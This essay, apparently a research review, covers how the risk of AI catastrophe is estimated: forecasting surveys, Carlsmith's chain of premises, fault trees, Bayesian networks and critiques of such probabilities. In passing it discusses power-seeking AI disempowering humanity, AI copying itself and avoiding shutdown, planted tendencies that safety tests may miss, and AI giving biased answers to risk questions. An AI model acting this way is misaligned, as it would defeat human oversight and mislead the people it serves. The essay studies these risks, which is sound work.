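Both studies use the same definition of a global catastrophe. In 2022, experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. In 2026, experts gave between 2% and 10%, depending on the scenario. Taken literally, these estimates mean that the risk fell during four years in which AI improved faster than most forecasters had expected.

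A more likely explanation is that the institute asked different people. The tournament's figures for AI came from about 30 specialists, while the panel has ten times as many experts, including economists and policy researchers. The tournament's question also had no scenario attached, and its participants debated for months with prizes at stake. Any of these differences could move a median by several percentage points.

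The form of the question can matter even more. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds and gave different examples of low-probability events, it was one in 15 million. An institute employee thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, because most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody has measured how much less.

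Comparing forecasts from different sources can mislead, as another large survey shows. In June 2026 the University of Queensland (2026) publicised a study of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and see group feedback between them. The experts thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody acts to reduce the risks. With practical precautions, the number fell to five. These figures can't be compared directly with the panel's 1% by 2030, because the study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy, while the panel's definition required more than 800 million deaths.

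Repeating a survey with new respondents solves only part of the problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that in surveys of AI researchers, the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2047 within a few years. The researchers may have been responding to real progress, but they may also have been following an old habit of predicting human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, whatever the current date.

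The panel can do better because it can put the same question to the same people. So far it has done this for the importance of AI by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both in the summer of 2025 and nine months later. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But about 74% of individuals stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. If the panel repeats its catastrophe questions in 2027, the results will begin a proper time series for risk.

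Even then, a well-made estimate for a fixed date such as 2100 should move unpredictably, apart from a slight fall with each safe year. If panellists could foresee that next year's evidence would raise their estimate, they should have raised it already. The annual risk could increase without pushing the estimate up, because the panel would have included the expected increase in its first answer. An estimate that kept rising from survey to survey would more probably mean that the forecasters were reacting too slowly.

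### How well the forecasters have done

There is some evidence that forecasters react too slowly to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that this would happen by then, and experts had given 8.6%. Across that question and three others about AI performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. Forecasters overestimated progress in green energy, so they didn't underestimate technology in general.

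Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The pooled forecast, which was the median of everyone's forecasts, was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

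Mechanical rules, such as extending the trend line on a graph, did as well as 169 people. But the rules had an advantage, because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or about unlikely events that then didn't happen. They are less useful for forecasting an AI catastrophe, because there is no past trend to extend. Extrapolating from a record of no such events gives a risk of zero, which nobody on either side believes.

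The Forecasting Research Institute had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run risk to trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The tournament's results therefore give no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 2.13% or the experts' 12%. Critics go further and argue that nobody can test skill at forecasting extreme risks. More of the questions will have answers in 2030.

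There has been less time to test the panel's forecasts, but one of them soon looked too low. When the round opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI system had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already most of the increase that the median expert had predicted for the year.

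People who follow AI closely have forecast its test scores more accurately. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for 2025 from 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Three-quarters thought that AI able to outperform people at every task would have more than a 10% chance of leading to something as bad as extinction. The group's median forecast was almost exactly right for a difficult mathematics test (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and for a set of machine-learning research problems. It was too low for a test of hacking skill (62%, against an actual 82%).

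The forecasters predicted the effects of AI progress less accurately than the progress itself. They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. If the effects of AI progress are harder to forecast than test scores, then catastrophe is likely to be among the harder things to forecast, because it would be one of those effects.

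Forecasters in the same survey estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Their median estimate was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much AI could help non-experts, but there is little evidence for this. Events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, and a company's rating of its own model does not measure how much the model helps non-experts. The later trial by Hong and colleagues did measure this, and AI helped novices less than specialists and superforecasters had expected.

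As in the tournament, beliefs about the longer term didn't predict accuracy. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later.

### What the worried and the sceptical disagree about

The institute ran its 2023 debate to find out why the tournament had changed so few minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The eleven worried participants were all specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had recommended them. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant worked for 31.

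The sceptics and the worried group debated a narrow kind of existential catastrophe, either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year. Permanent disempowerment would not count. The sceptics' median estimate hardly moved, from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, but part of that fall was unrelated to the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to policymakers and the public starting to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

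Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. The two sides also made similar forecasts of AI capability. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Since both sides already expected capability to keep growing and still differed by a factor of more than 100 about the risk, evidence of that growth may not settle their disagreement.

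Rosenberg and colleagues identified four main disagreements:

- how long it will take AI to go far beyond humans in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger.

The worried group gave a median date of 2045 for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future, while the sceptics gave a median of 2450.

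The two groups had different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans arrived.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, while the worried group would become somewhat less worried without one. On average, the answer would shrink the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 points.

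Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a question that counted as fairly informative with a worried person who puts the risk at 25% and gives some reassuring result a 20% chance. The person's estimate would fall to 6.2% with that result and rise to 29.7% without it. The weighted average of the two must still be 25%, because people can't consistently expect their future estimates to be lower than their present ones. Even after the good news, this person's estimate would be about fifty times the median sceptic's.

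The two groups also wanted different evidence. Alignment research would move the worried group most, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and actual demonstrations of AI seeking power. A single piece of news may therefore shift only one group. When opinion is this divided, a pooled median depends heavily on how many people the organiser recruits from each group, and it may hardly respond to evidence that would greatly change the minds of half the panel.

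One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that trusted people changing their minds suggests important new evidence has appeared. Responding to that signal is sensible for an individual, but if panellists revise their estimates partly because other panellists have revised theirs, their errors become more correlated, and a small change in the evidence can shift the pooled forecast substantially.

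## The view that the risk can be broken into parts and modelled

When a pooled forecast changes, it is hard to tell why. The panellists may have learned something about AI, about governments, or only about each other's opinions. Some people would therefore replace the overall guess with a chain of smaller questions, such as whether anyone will be able to build a dangerous AI system and whether people could stop it. Each question needs its own evidence, and people who disagree about the overall risk can find out which questions they answer differently. Engineers have assessed nuclear reactors this way for half a century.

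### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of premises for AI comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that make plans, understand how power works in the world, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. He assigned each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true.

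| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
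| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the third premise a probability of only 40% because fifty years is a long time to make progress, and because he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before release. On the fifth, he notes that $1 trillion in damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control, though a world that had let that much damage happen would already be in serious trouble.

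In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Modest changes to those figures are enough to produce a similar rise. If each of the first five probabilities increases by a seventh, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes 74%, the product reaches 10%.

The product of many probabilities is sensitive to changes in each of them. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, while six at 50% give 1.6%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. His revision from 5% to just over 10% is therefore weak evidence that the risk itself had risen.

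### Objections to the chain

Multiplying gives the right answer only if each probability assumes that the earlier premises came true, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose humanity is either good or bad at handling dangerous technology, with equal chances. Three safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing if humanity is good at this and a 90% chance if it is bad. Considered separately, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying gives a 12.5% chance that all three fail. But if the first safeguard fails, humanity is probably bad at this, so the second has an 82% chance of failing. The correct chance that all three fail is 36.5%. Carlsmith warns that people may treat his premises as less connected than they are.

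The number of premises may also affect the answer. People hesitate to call anything 98% likely, so every extra premise tends to lower the product. Carlsmith reworked his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check because he was used to the six-premise version and was trying to be consistent. But he also points out that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen.

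*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay on the statistics of such chains, reports a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, who answered a version of Carlsmith's questions that assumes human-level AI gets built. Their average answers multiply to 18.7%, but when asked directly for the overall risk, they gave an average of 23.2%. Among the 14 who considered themselves experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. Both gaps are in the direction the objection implies, which is some independent evidence for it, though the gaps are small compared with the disagreements between people.

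A chain of conditions also leaves out disasters that happen in other ways. For example, somebody might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, but his estimate excludes disasters in which people misuse AI. The alignment researcher Nate Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, called Carlsmith's 5% estimate much too low. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that Carlsmith requires six conditions to all hold, whereas in Soares's later account any one of several conditions is enough for catastrophe. Four independent routes to catastrophe at 5% each would give a total of 18.5%, but if the same safeguard blocked all four, the total could be close to 5%.

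### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. They look for ways that humanity could survive the next few thousand years, and find four:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
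- Some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues' definition of destruction includes near-extinction and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. It falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance, and rises to 66% if each has a 10% chance.

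Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is at least 5% and that lower figures require too much confidence. Suppose there is at most an 80% chance that scientific barriers or a ban will prevent extremely powerful AI. The chance of such AI is then at least 20%, so keeping the total risk below 5% requires at least a 75% chance that good goals or human oversight will save humanity. They find that hard to justify for systems whose interests may conflict with those of humans, and whose overseers would have to avoid any serious mistake for thousands of years.

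This approach usefully requires sceptics to explain how humanity survives. It uses the same arithmetic as Carlsmith's, but omitting a way to survive makes this estimate too high, whereas omitting a route to disaster makes Carlsmith's too low. Someone who had no idea about the questions and answered 50% to each would get 6.25% from this list and 1.6% from Carlsmith's, so part of the difference between the two approaches comes from how many questions they ask. The longer period matters too, since a ban on AI research is much more likely to last until 2070 than for several thousand years.

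### Uncertainty about each link

A person who is unsure of the probabilities in a chain can get very different answers from the same beliefs, depending on whether they take the mean or the median. Suppose a catastrophe requires two things to happen, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Of the four equally likely combinations, one gives a risk of 81%, two give 9%, and one gives 1%. The mean is 25%, but the median is only 9%, because one low probability is enough to make the product small, however high the other is.

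*'Dissolving' AI Risk* applies this idea to the survey. In each of 5,000 rounds, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six questions and multiplied the answers together. About half the products were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or more. The geometric mean, which gives much less weight to the few very high results than an ordinary average does, was 1.6%. The essay concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

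That conclusion may be right, but 1.6% is not the chance of catastrophe. In the example with two links, a bettor should use 25%, because that is how often catastrophe would happen over many repetitions. The median describes a typical possibility, whereas the mean also includes the terrible ones. The method also combines different people's answers to different questions, so it ignores the tendency of pessimists to be pessimistic throughout. If the two links in the example were always both at 10% or both at 90%, the mean would rise to 41%. This correlation could also explain why the survey's direct estimates were higher than the products, even if the number of questions caused no bias.

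The result matters for trends because it implies that new evidence should easily change estimates of the risk. If the risk is below 3% in half the possibilities and above 50% in a few, good evidence about one step in the argument could cut the estimate to almost nothing or multiply it several times. The essay suggests finding out whether people could contain an AI system that had started to gain power, because this would do most to show whether the risk is low or high.

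### How engineers assess a reactor

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the engineering version of this approach to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. That study was the first large one to use fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system.

A fault tree works backwards from the disaster. Suppose a reactor overheats if both of its pumps fail or if the main pipe breaks. If each pump has a one in 100 chance of failing in a given year and the pipe has a one in 100,000 chance of breaking, the chance of overheating is about 11 in 100,000. An event tree then works forwards from the overheating. If the emergency cooling fails one time in 100 and the containment building fails one time in ten, the chance of radiation escaping is about one in nine million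 a year.

The pump example shows how such a calculation can go wrong. If there is a one in 1,000 chance of a flood that disables both pumps, overheating becomes ten times as likely, and testing each pump separately would not reveal this. Engineers can look for such common causes because they know how a reactor works and how its parts can fail. They also have long records of pumps and pipes. Jackson and colleagues think the biggest gap for AI is in knowing how systems work and can fail, because general-purpose systems operate in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that nobody has specified.

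### Two methods for AI

Recent work on AI has developed two main methods. The first, by Murray and colleagues, estimates the damage from particular scenarios. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, modellers choose representative combinations of an attacker, a target and a means of attack. For each one, they calculate

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that every step succeeds × damage per success

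The modellers use historical data to estimate what these quantities would be without AI. They then show experts how an AI system scored on relevant tests and ask how much a system with that score would change each quantity. Because the experts are unsure and disagree, the modellers represent each answer as a range of values, weighted by how likely each value is. A computer repeatedly draws a value from every range to produce a range of estimates for the total damage.

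Suppose 100 criminal groups each make ten attacks a year, a tenth of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups by a fifth, doubles their attempts and makes each attempt one and a half times as likely to succeed, the damage rises to $360 million, although no single factor more than doubles. A companion study modelled different types of hacking attack and found that AI increased the expected damage across them. In some cases attackers gained new abilities, while in others they could make more attempts or needed less skill.

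The other method, which Jackson and several colleagues proposed earlier in 2026, uses Bayesian networks. The modeller draws a diagram of the things that affect the outcome, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A table gives the chance of each effect for every combination of its causes. For example, in a very small network, the chance of a serious attack this year might depend on two causes.

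| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| AI can find new software flaws | 20% | 4% |
| AI cannot find them | 2% | 1% |

If there is a 30% chance that the AI has this ability, and weak and strong defences are equally likely, the risk is 4.7%. Suppose the AI then passes a test that 90% of capable systems and 20% of incapable ones pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it has the ability rises to 66%, and the risk rises to 8.4%. If it had failed, the risk would have fallen to 2%.

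Bayesian networks are attractive for tracking a trend because the modeller decides beforehand how much each kind of evidence should count, so the estimate can't change with anyone's mood. Regulators could also set a limit in advance and require an audit or a pause when the estimate passes it. But the arrows between variables can't form a loop, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. The probability tables also grow quickly, since an effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows.

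Neither method has yet produced an estimate of existential risk. The published models of both kinds concern cyberattacks, for which at least some records exist.

### Disasters that nobody has listed

Both methods require somebody to list what could go wrong. A model that covers only some of the possible disasters gives a minimum for the risk. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in a workshop of 22 experts thought many current models may give only such a minimum. A minimum can help people choose between precautions, but it can't show that a system is safe.

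In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to lengthen the list. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined, and those nobody has thought of yet. One team would write detailed scenarios, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each was and what it would cost. The teams would repeat this regularly, gradually moving events out of the unimagined group.

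US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a government programme asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specified the time of day and wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues expect such detail to curb both complacency and excessive pessimism, because a vaguely feared event may look much less likely once somebody has to spell out every step.

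The proposal would make trends harder to measure. Each new scenario the writers added would raise the total estimated risk, even if the actual risk had not changed. To find the real change, the underwriters would have to estimate the new scenarios for earlier years too. Insurers also have far more experience pricing the risk of a dirty bomb than the risk of civilisation ending.

### Where the numbers come from

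Even a complete list would need numbers, and people can assign very different numbers to the same chain of events. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that research on dangerous flu viruses causes a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it spreads, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources on existential hazards, and every source that discussed AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion. They also rated the available methods on four criteria. The ratings are informal, but they show what a modeller gains and loses by moving from simple to complex methods.

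| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey of opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Simple chain or extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault tree | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian network | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

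No method does well on everything. Bayesian networks do well because they can represent connected causes, but Beard and colleagues warn that when evidence is scarce, the result depends heavily on the modeller's starting probabilities. For AI, they recommend more use of structured discussion, in which experts explain their estimates and then revise them.

Combining experts' answers separately for each link can also distort the overall estimate. Suppose three people give the two links in a chain probabilities of 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 90% and 90%. The median for each link is 90%, and multiplying the two medians gives a risk of 81%. But multiplying each person's own answers gives risks of 9%, 9% and 81%, which have a median of 9%.

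The links also tend to be correlated. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, yet most current models treat such abilities as independent. A model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten quantities has 45. Many workshop participants doubted that very detailed models were worth the effort, because estimating all those correlations may add more uncertainty than it removes.

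Few experts understand both AI and the relevant field, such as virology, so some modellers have asked AI systems to answer as if they were experts. This is cheap, and the answers are sometimes similar to those of real experts. But an AI system then helps to estimate the danger from systems like itself, and Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable systems might recognise the purpose of the questions and give biased answers.

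Modellers cannot check a model of AI catastrophe against past cases, the way insurers check flood models against flood records, and waiting for a catastrophe to supply the evidence would defeat the model's purpose. They can instead vary each input to see how much the result changes, or build several models and see whether they rank precautions in the same order. These checks can reveal that a model is fragile, but several models may agree because they share a mistaken assumption.

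Testing single links by experiment is more promising, as Hong and colleagues did for laboratory skill in their trial with novices. A model based on experts' prior forecasts would have more than doubled the value of that link, but the trial found no clear effect.

### Which links measurement can update

A model can show which way the risk is moving even if its estimate of the risk's size is wrong. Suppose the risk is the product of a part that researchers can measure and a part they can only guess. If the guessed part stays the same, doubling the measured part doubles the risk, whatever the guess was. But defences and laws change as well, so a modeller has to give a reason for holding the guessed part fixed.

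Evidence about AI progress and investment bears most directly on the first two premises in Carlsmith's chain. After the advances of 2026, someone could reasonably treat both as almost certain. Setting them to 100% and leaving the others unchanged raises his original estimate from 5.1% to 9.9%. Further gains in capability could raise the estimate above 9.9% only by changing the probabilities of the later premises. They might well do so, because Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise allowed for decades of work on alignment, and there would be much less time for that work if powerful systems arrived early.

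Researchers can measure parts of the third premise, for instance by planting dangerous tendencies in AI systems and counting how often safety tests miss them, but results from today's systems may not hold for more capable ones. Incidents that cost millions of dollars give some evidence about the fourth premise, which concerns damage in the trillions. The fifth has no comparable evidence, because nobody has seen an AI system try to take control from humanity with any prospect of success. The sixth is mainly a judgement about what makes a future worth having, so no experiment could settle it.

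Models of misuse contain more links that researchers can measure. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) stress that test scores are inputs to a risk model and can't replace one, because the danger also depends on who the attackers are and what they attack. Security agencies can count attacks, and researchers can measure what an attempt costs and how often each step succeeds against working defences. With a few years of such data, a model could probably show whether the expected damage from AI-assisted hacking was rising. Researchers would still have to guess the chance that a very damaging attack escalates into one that kills a tenth of humanity, and the chance that humanity never recovers. If the true chance of escalation rose from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the risk of catastrophe would grow tenfold without any change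 in the attack data.

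## The view that the estimates are too unreliable to guide policy

Every estimate in the last two sections depends on at least one guessed number, and some critics conclude that governments should ignore the results. Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), make the best-known case for this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of unjustified forecasts of AI catastrophe. They don't mind academics or companies making such forecasts, and they accept that one-off events can have probabilities. But they argue that a government owes the people it restricts a justification that reasonable people could accept, and if the restriction is based on a forecast, the forecaster has to supply that justification. If Narayanan and Kapoor announced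 an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for evidence. A ban on releasing open-weight models would burden companies and users, who could fairly ask where the estimate of the danger came from.

A probability used to guide policy must be justifiable to sceptics. This is a stricter requirement than accuracy, since a forecaster with excellent intuition about AI might still be unable to justify a law. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right: pointing to similar past cases, deriving the number from a theory, or asking for trust based on a good forecasting record. They argue that all three fail for human extinction from AI.

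### Past cases and theory

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar, which is accurate enough for setting premiums. The risk of a political event is harder to estimate this way. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever left it, but Tetlock pointed out that forecasters could still compare the case with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions.

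People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps to estimate the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether they will lose control of it. They admit that other forecasts have the same problem to a lesser degree. The problem remains if the estimate is treated as a personal degree of belief. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* cites the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that a person must still decide what kind of event they are judging. Human extinction from AI could count as a new technology going wrong or as a catastrophe for a whole species, and these descriptions suggest different probabilities.

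Asteroid risk is an example of a risk that can be estimated on adequate grounds. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. From these they can work out how impacts become rarer as their energy increases, and extend the relationship to larger impacts. They can then use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to estimate the energy needed to darken the skies for long enough to ruin world agriculture. The risk is the frequency of impacts above that energy. This estimate rests on both data and theory, and anyone can check each step.

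Even plentiful data cannot support a reliable estimate without a theory that justifies extrapolating from them. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, uses the example of a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, which found that the chance of an attack falls in a regular way as the death toll rises. Extending this pattern to the whole human population gives a three in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction within 50 years. But the pattern holds over about three powers of ten in the death toll, and the calculation extends it over seven more. An error of 0.5 in the exponent that describes the pattern would change the answer about 3,000-fold, and the study found that the exponent had varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period it covered.

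AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, and there is no equivalent of orbital mechanics for forecasting its risks. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. Even if they are right, their estimates don't help to predict whether people would lose control of it. Grey and Segerie, who take the risk seriously, agree that there is no standard method for calculating it. titotal notes that even for asteroids, the data can't show whether humanity would manage to deflect one.

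Narayanan and Kapoor restated their argument in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and research might settle the question. Early that year, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements soon resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative in this sense, but not nuclear war, because more observation now would not reveal whether a war will happen. A probability that reflects only ignorance can still be useful, since the 2% estimate for YR4 was a good reason to keep measuring.

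### Whether a track record can replace an explanation

Superforecasters have earned some trust without explaining every forecast. But Narayanan and Kapoor think skill at predicting elections is no more likely to carry over to AI extinction than to an alien landing. Nobody can wait to see whether the extinction forecasts are right, which is also a problem. Reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict each other's answers, helps with the wait but doesn't show whether the skill carries over.

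Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't be used to tell whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. In their thought experiment, forecasters F and G answer different sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They estimate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score.

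They derive these numbers in a footnote. If G's floor is ε, the forecasters differ on only a fraction ε of questions, and F's average advantage under the logarithmic score is proportional to ε². Luck affects each forecaster's score far more, so the number of questions needed grows as 1/ε⁴, which is 100 million when ε is 0.01. The footnote omits constants that raise the figure to about two billion.

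Most of that luck disappears if F and G answer the same questions, as people in a tournament do. On 99% of questions their forecasts are identical, so their scores are too. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, give formulas for comparing two forecasters on the same events. Applied to F and G under the logarithmic score, they give an average advantage per question of about ε²/4 and a variance of about ε²/4. A normal curve has 95% of its area above a point 1.645 standard deviations below its mean, so the number of questions needed is roughly

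N = 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² = 10.8/ε²

With a 1% floor, N is about 108,000 questions, and the Brier score needs about 80,000 rather than a trillion. Both are far more questions than any real tournament has. The 2022 tournament had 172.

Only about 1,080 of the 108,000 questions would have true probabilities below 1%, and the comparison would depend entirely on the five or so of those events that happened. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, proves a similar result for forecasts of extreme values, such as a bank's worst losses. In that setting, the number of times the outcome falls beyond a forecast limits the comparison, and adding ordinary days hardly helps.

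A short record also tends to make people who give low estimates look more accurate than they are. Among 800 questions, about eight would have true probabilities below 1%, and there is a 96% chance that none of those events would happen. If none did, F would beat G, but so would a reckless forecaster who called all eight events impossible. Coelho shows that when surprises are rare, a standard statistical test tends to favour the less cautious forecaster, regardless of which is better. In 250-day periods of stock-market data, 18.4% of the significant results favouring the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those favouring the more cautious one.

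Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call systematic exaggeration of small risks undetectable. Their example needs so many questions because hardly any of them concern rare events. A tournament made up entirely of events with chances below 1% would need only about 1,100 questions, and gross exaggeration would show up with fewer. If someone correctly gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of them happened. Finer differences are harder to detect, and for forecasts of a whole range of outcomes, *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) notes that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from one that is wrong about the extremes. An organiser could still learn a good deal about who exaggerates familiar rare risks, such as volcanic eruptions and plane crashes, but it is harder to tell whether people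 who judge those risks well will also judge AI well.

### Whether the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because of who makes them. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. In the AI safety community, a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause. Forecasters overlap heavily with effective altruists, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Plenty of evidence would correct these biases, but there is so little that people may keep the beliefs they started with.

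Scoring may also push estimates up. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a zero chance to something that then happens, but no comparable penalty on anyone who calls a one-in-a-million event a 1% risk. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster who has only a range in mind should report the higher end. The Brier score can instead reward a forecaster who dismisses a small risk because, as Serafini and colleagues point out, a forecast of zero scores better on average than any forecast more than twice the true probability.

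In a footnote on the logarithmic score, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a forecaster who is unsure of the probability expects to score best by reporting the mean of the values they consider possible. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in a million, one in 10,000 or one in 100. The mean is about 0.34%, or 34 times the median of 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor think the median may be closer to what people mean by their true belief. But the mean is the right figure for a bet, as it was for the uncertain chains in the previous section, so reporting it doesn't inflate the risk.

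People who are trying to be modest can also inflate their estimates. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a huge eruption within 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000. Ed has treated his ignorance as evidence that the event is fairly likely. Others may then repeat a figure like his, assuming someone had good reasons for it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the published medians of the 2022 tournament to have a similar effect on later medians, since they are an obvious starting point for forecasters paid to predict each other's answers.

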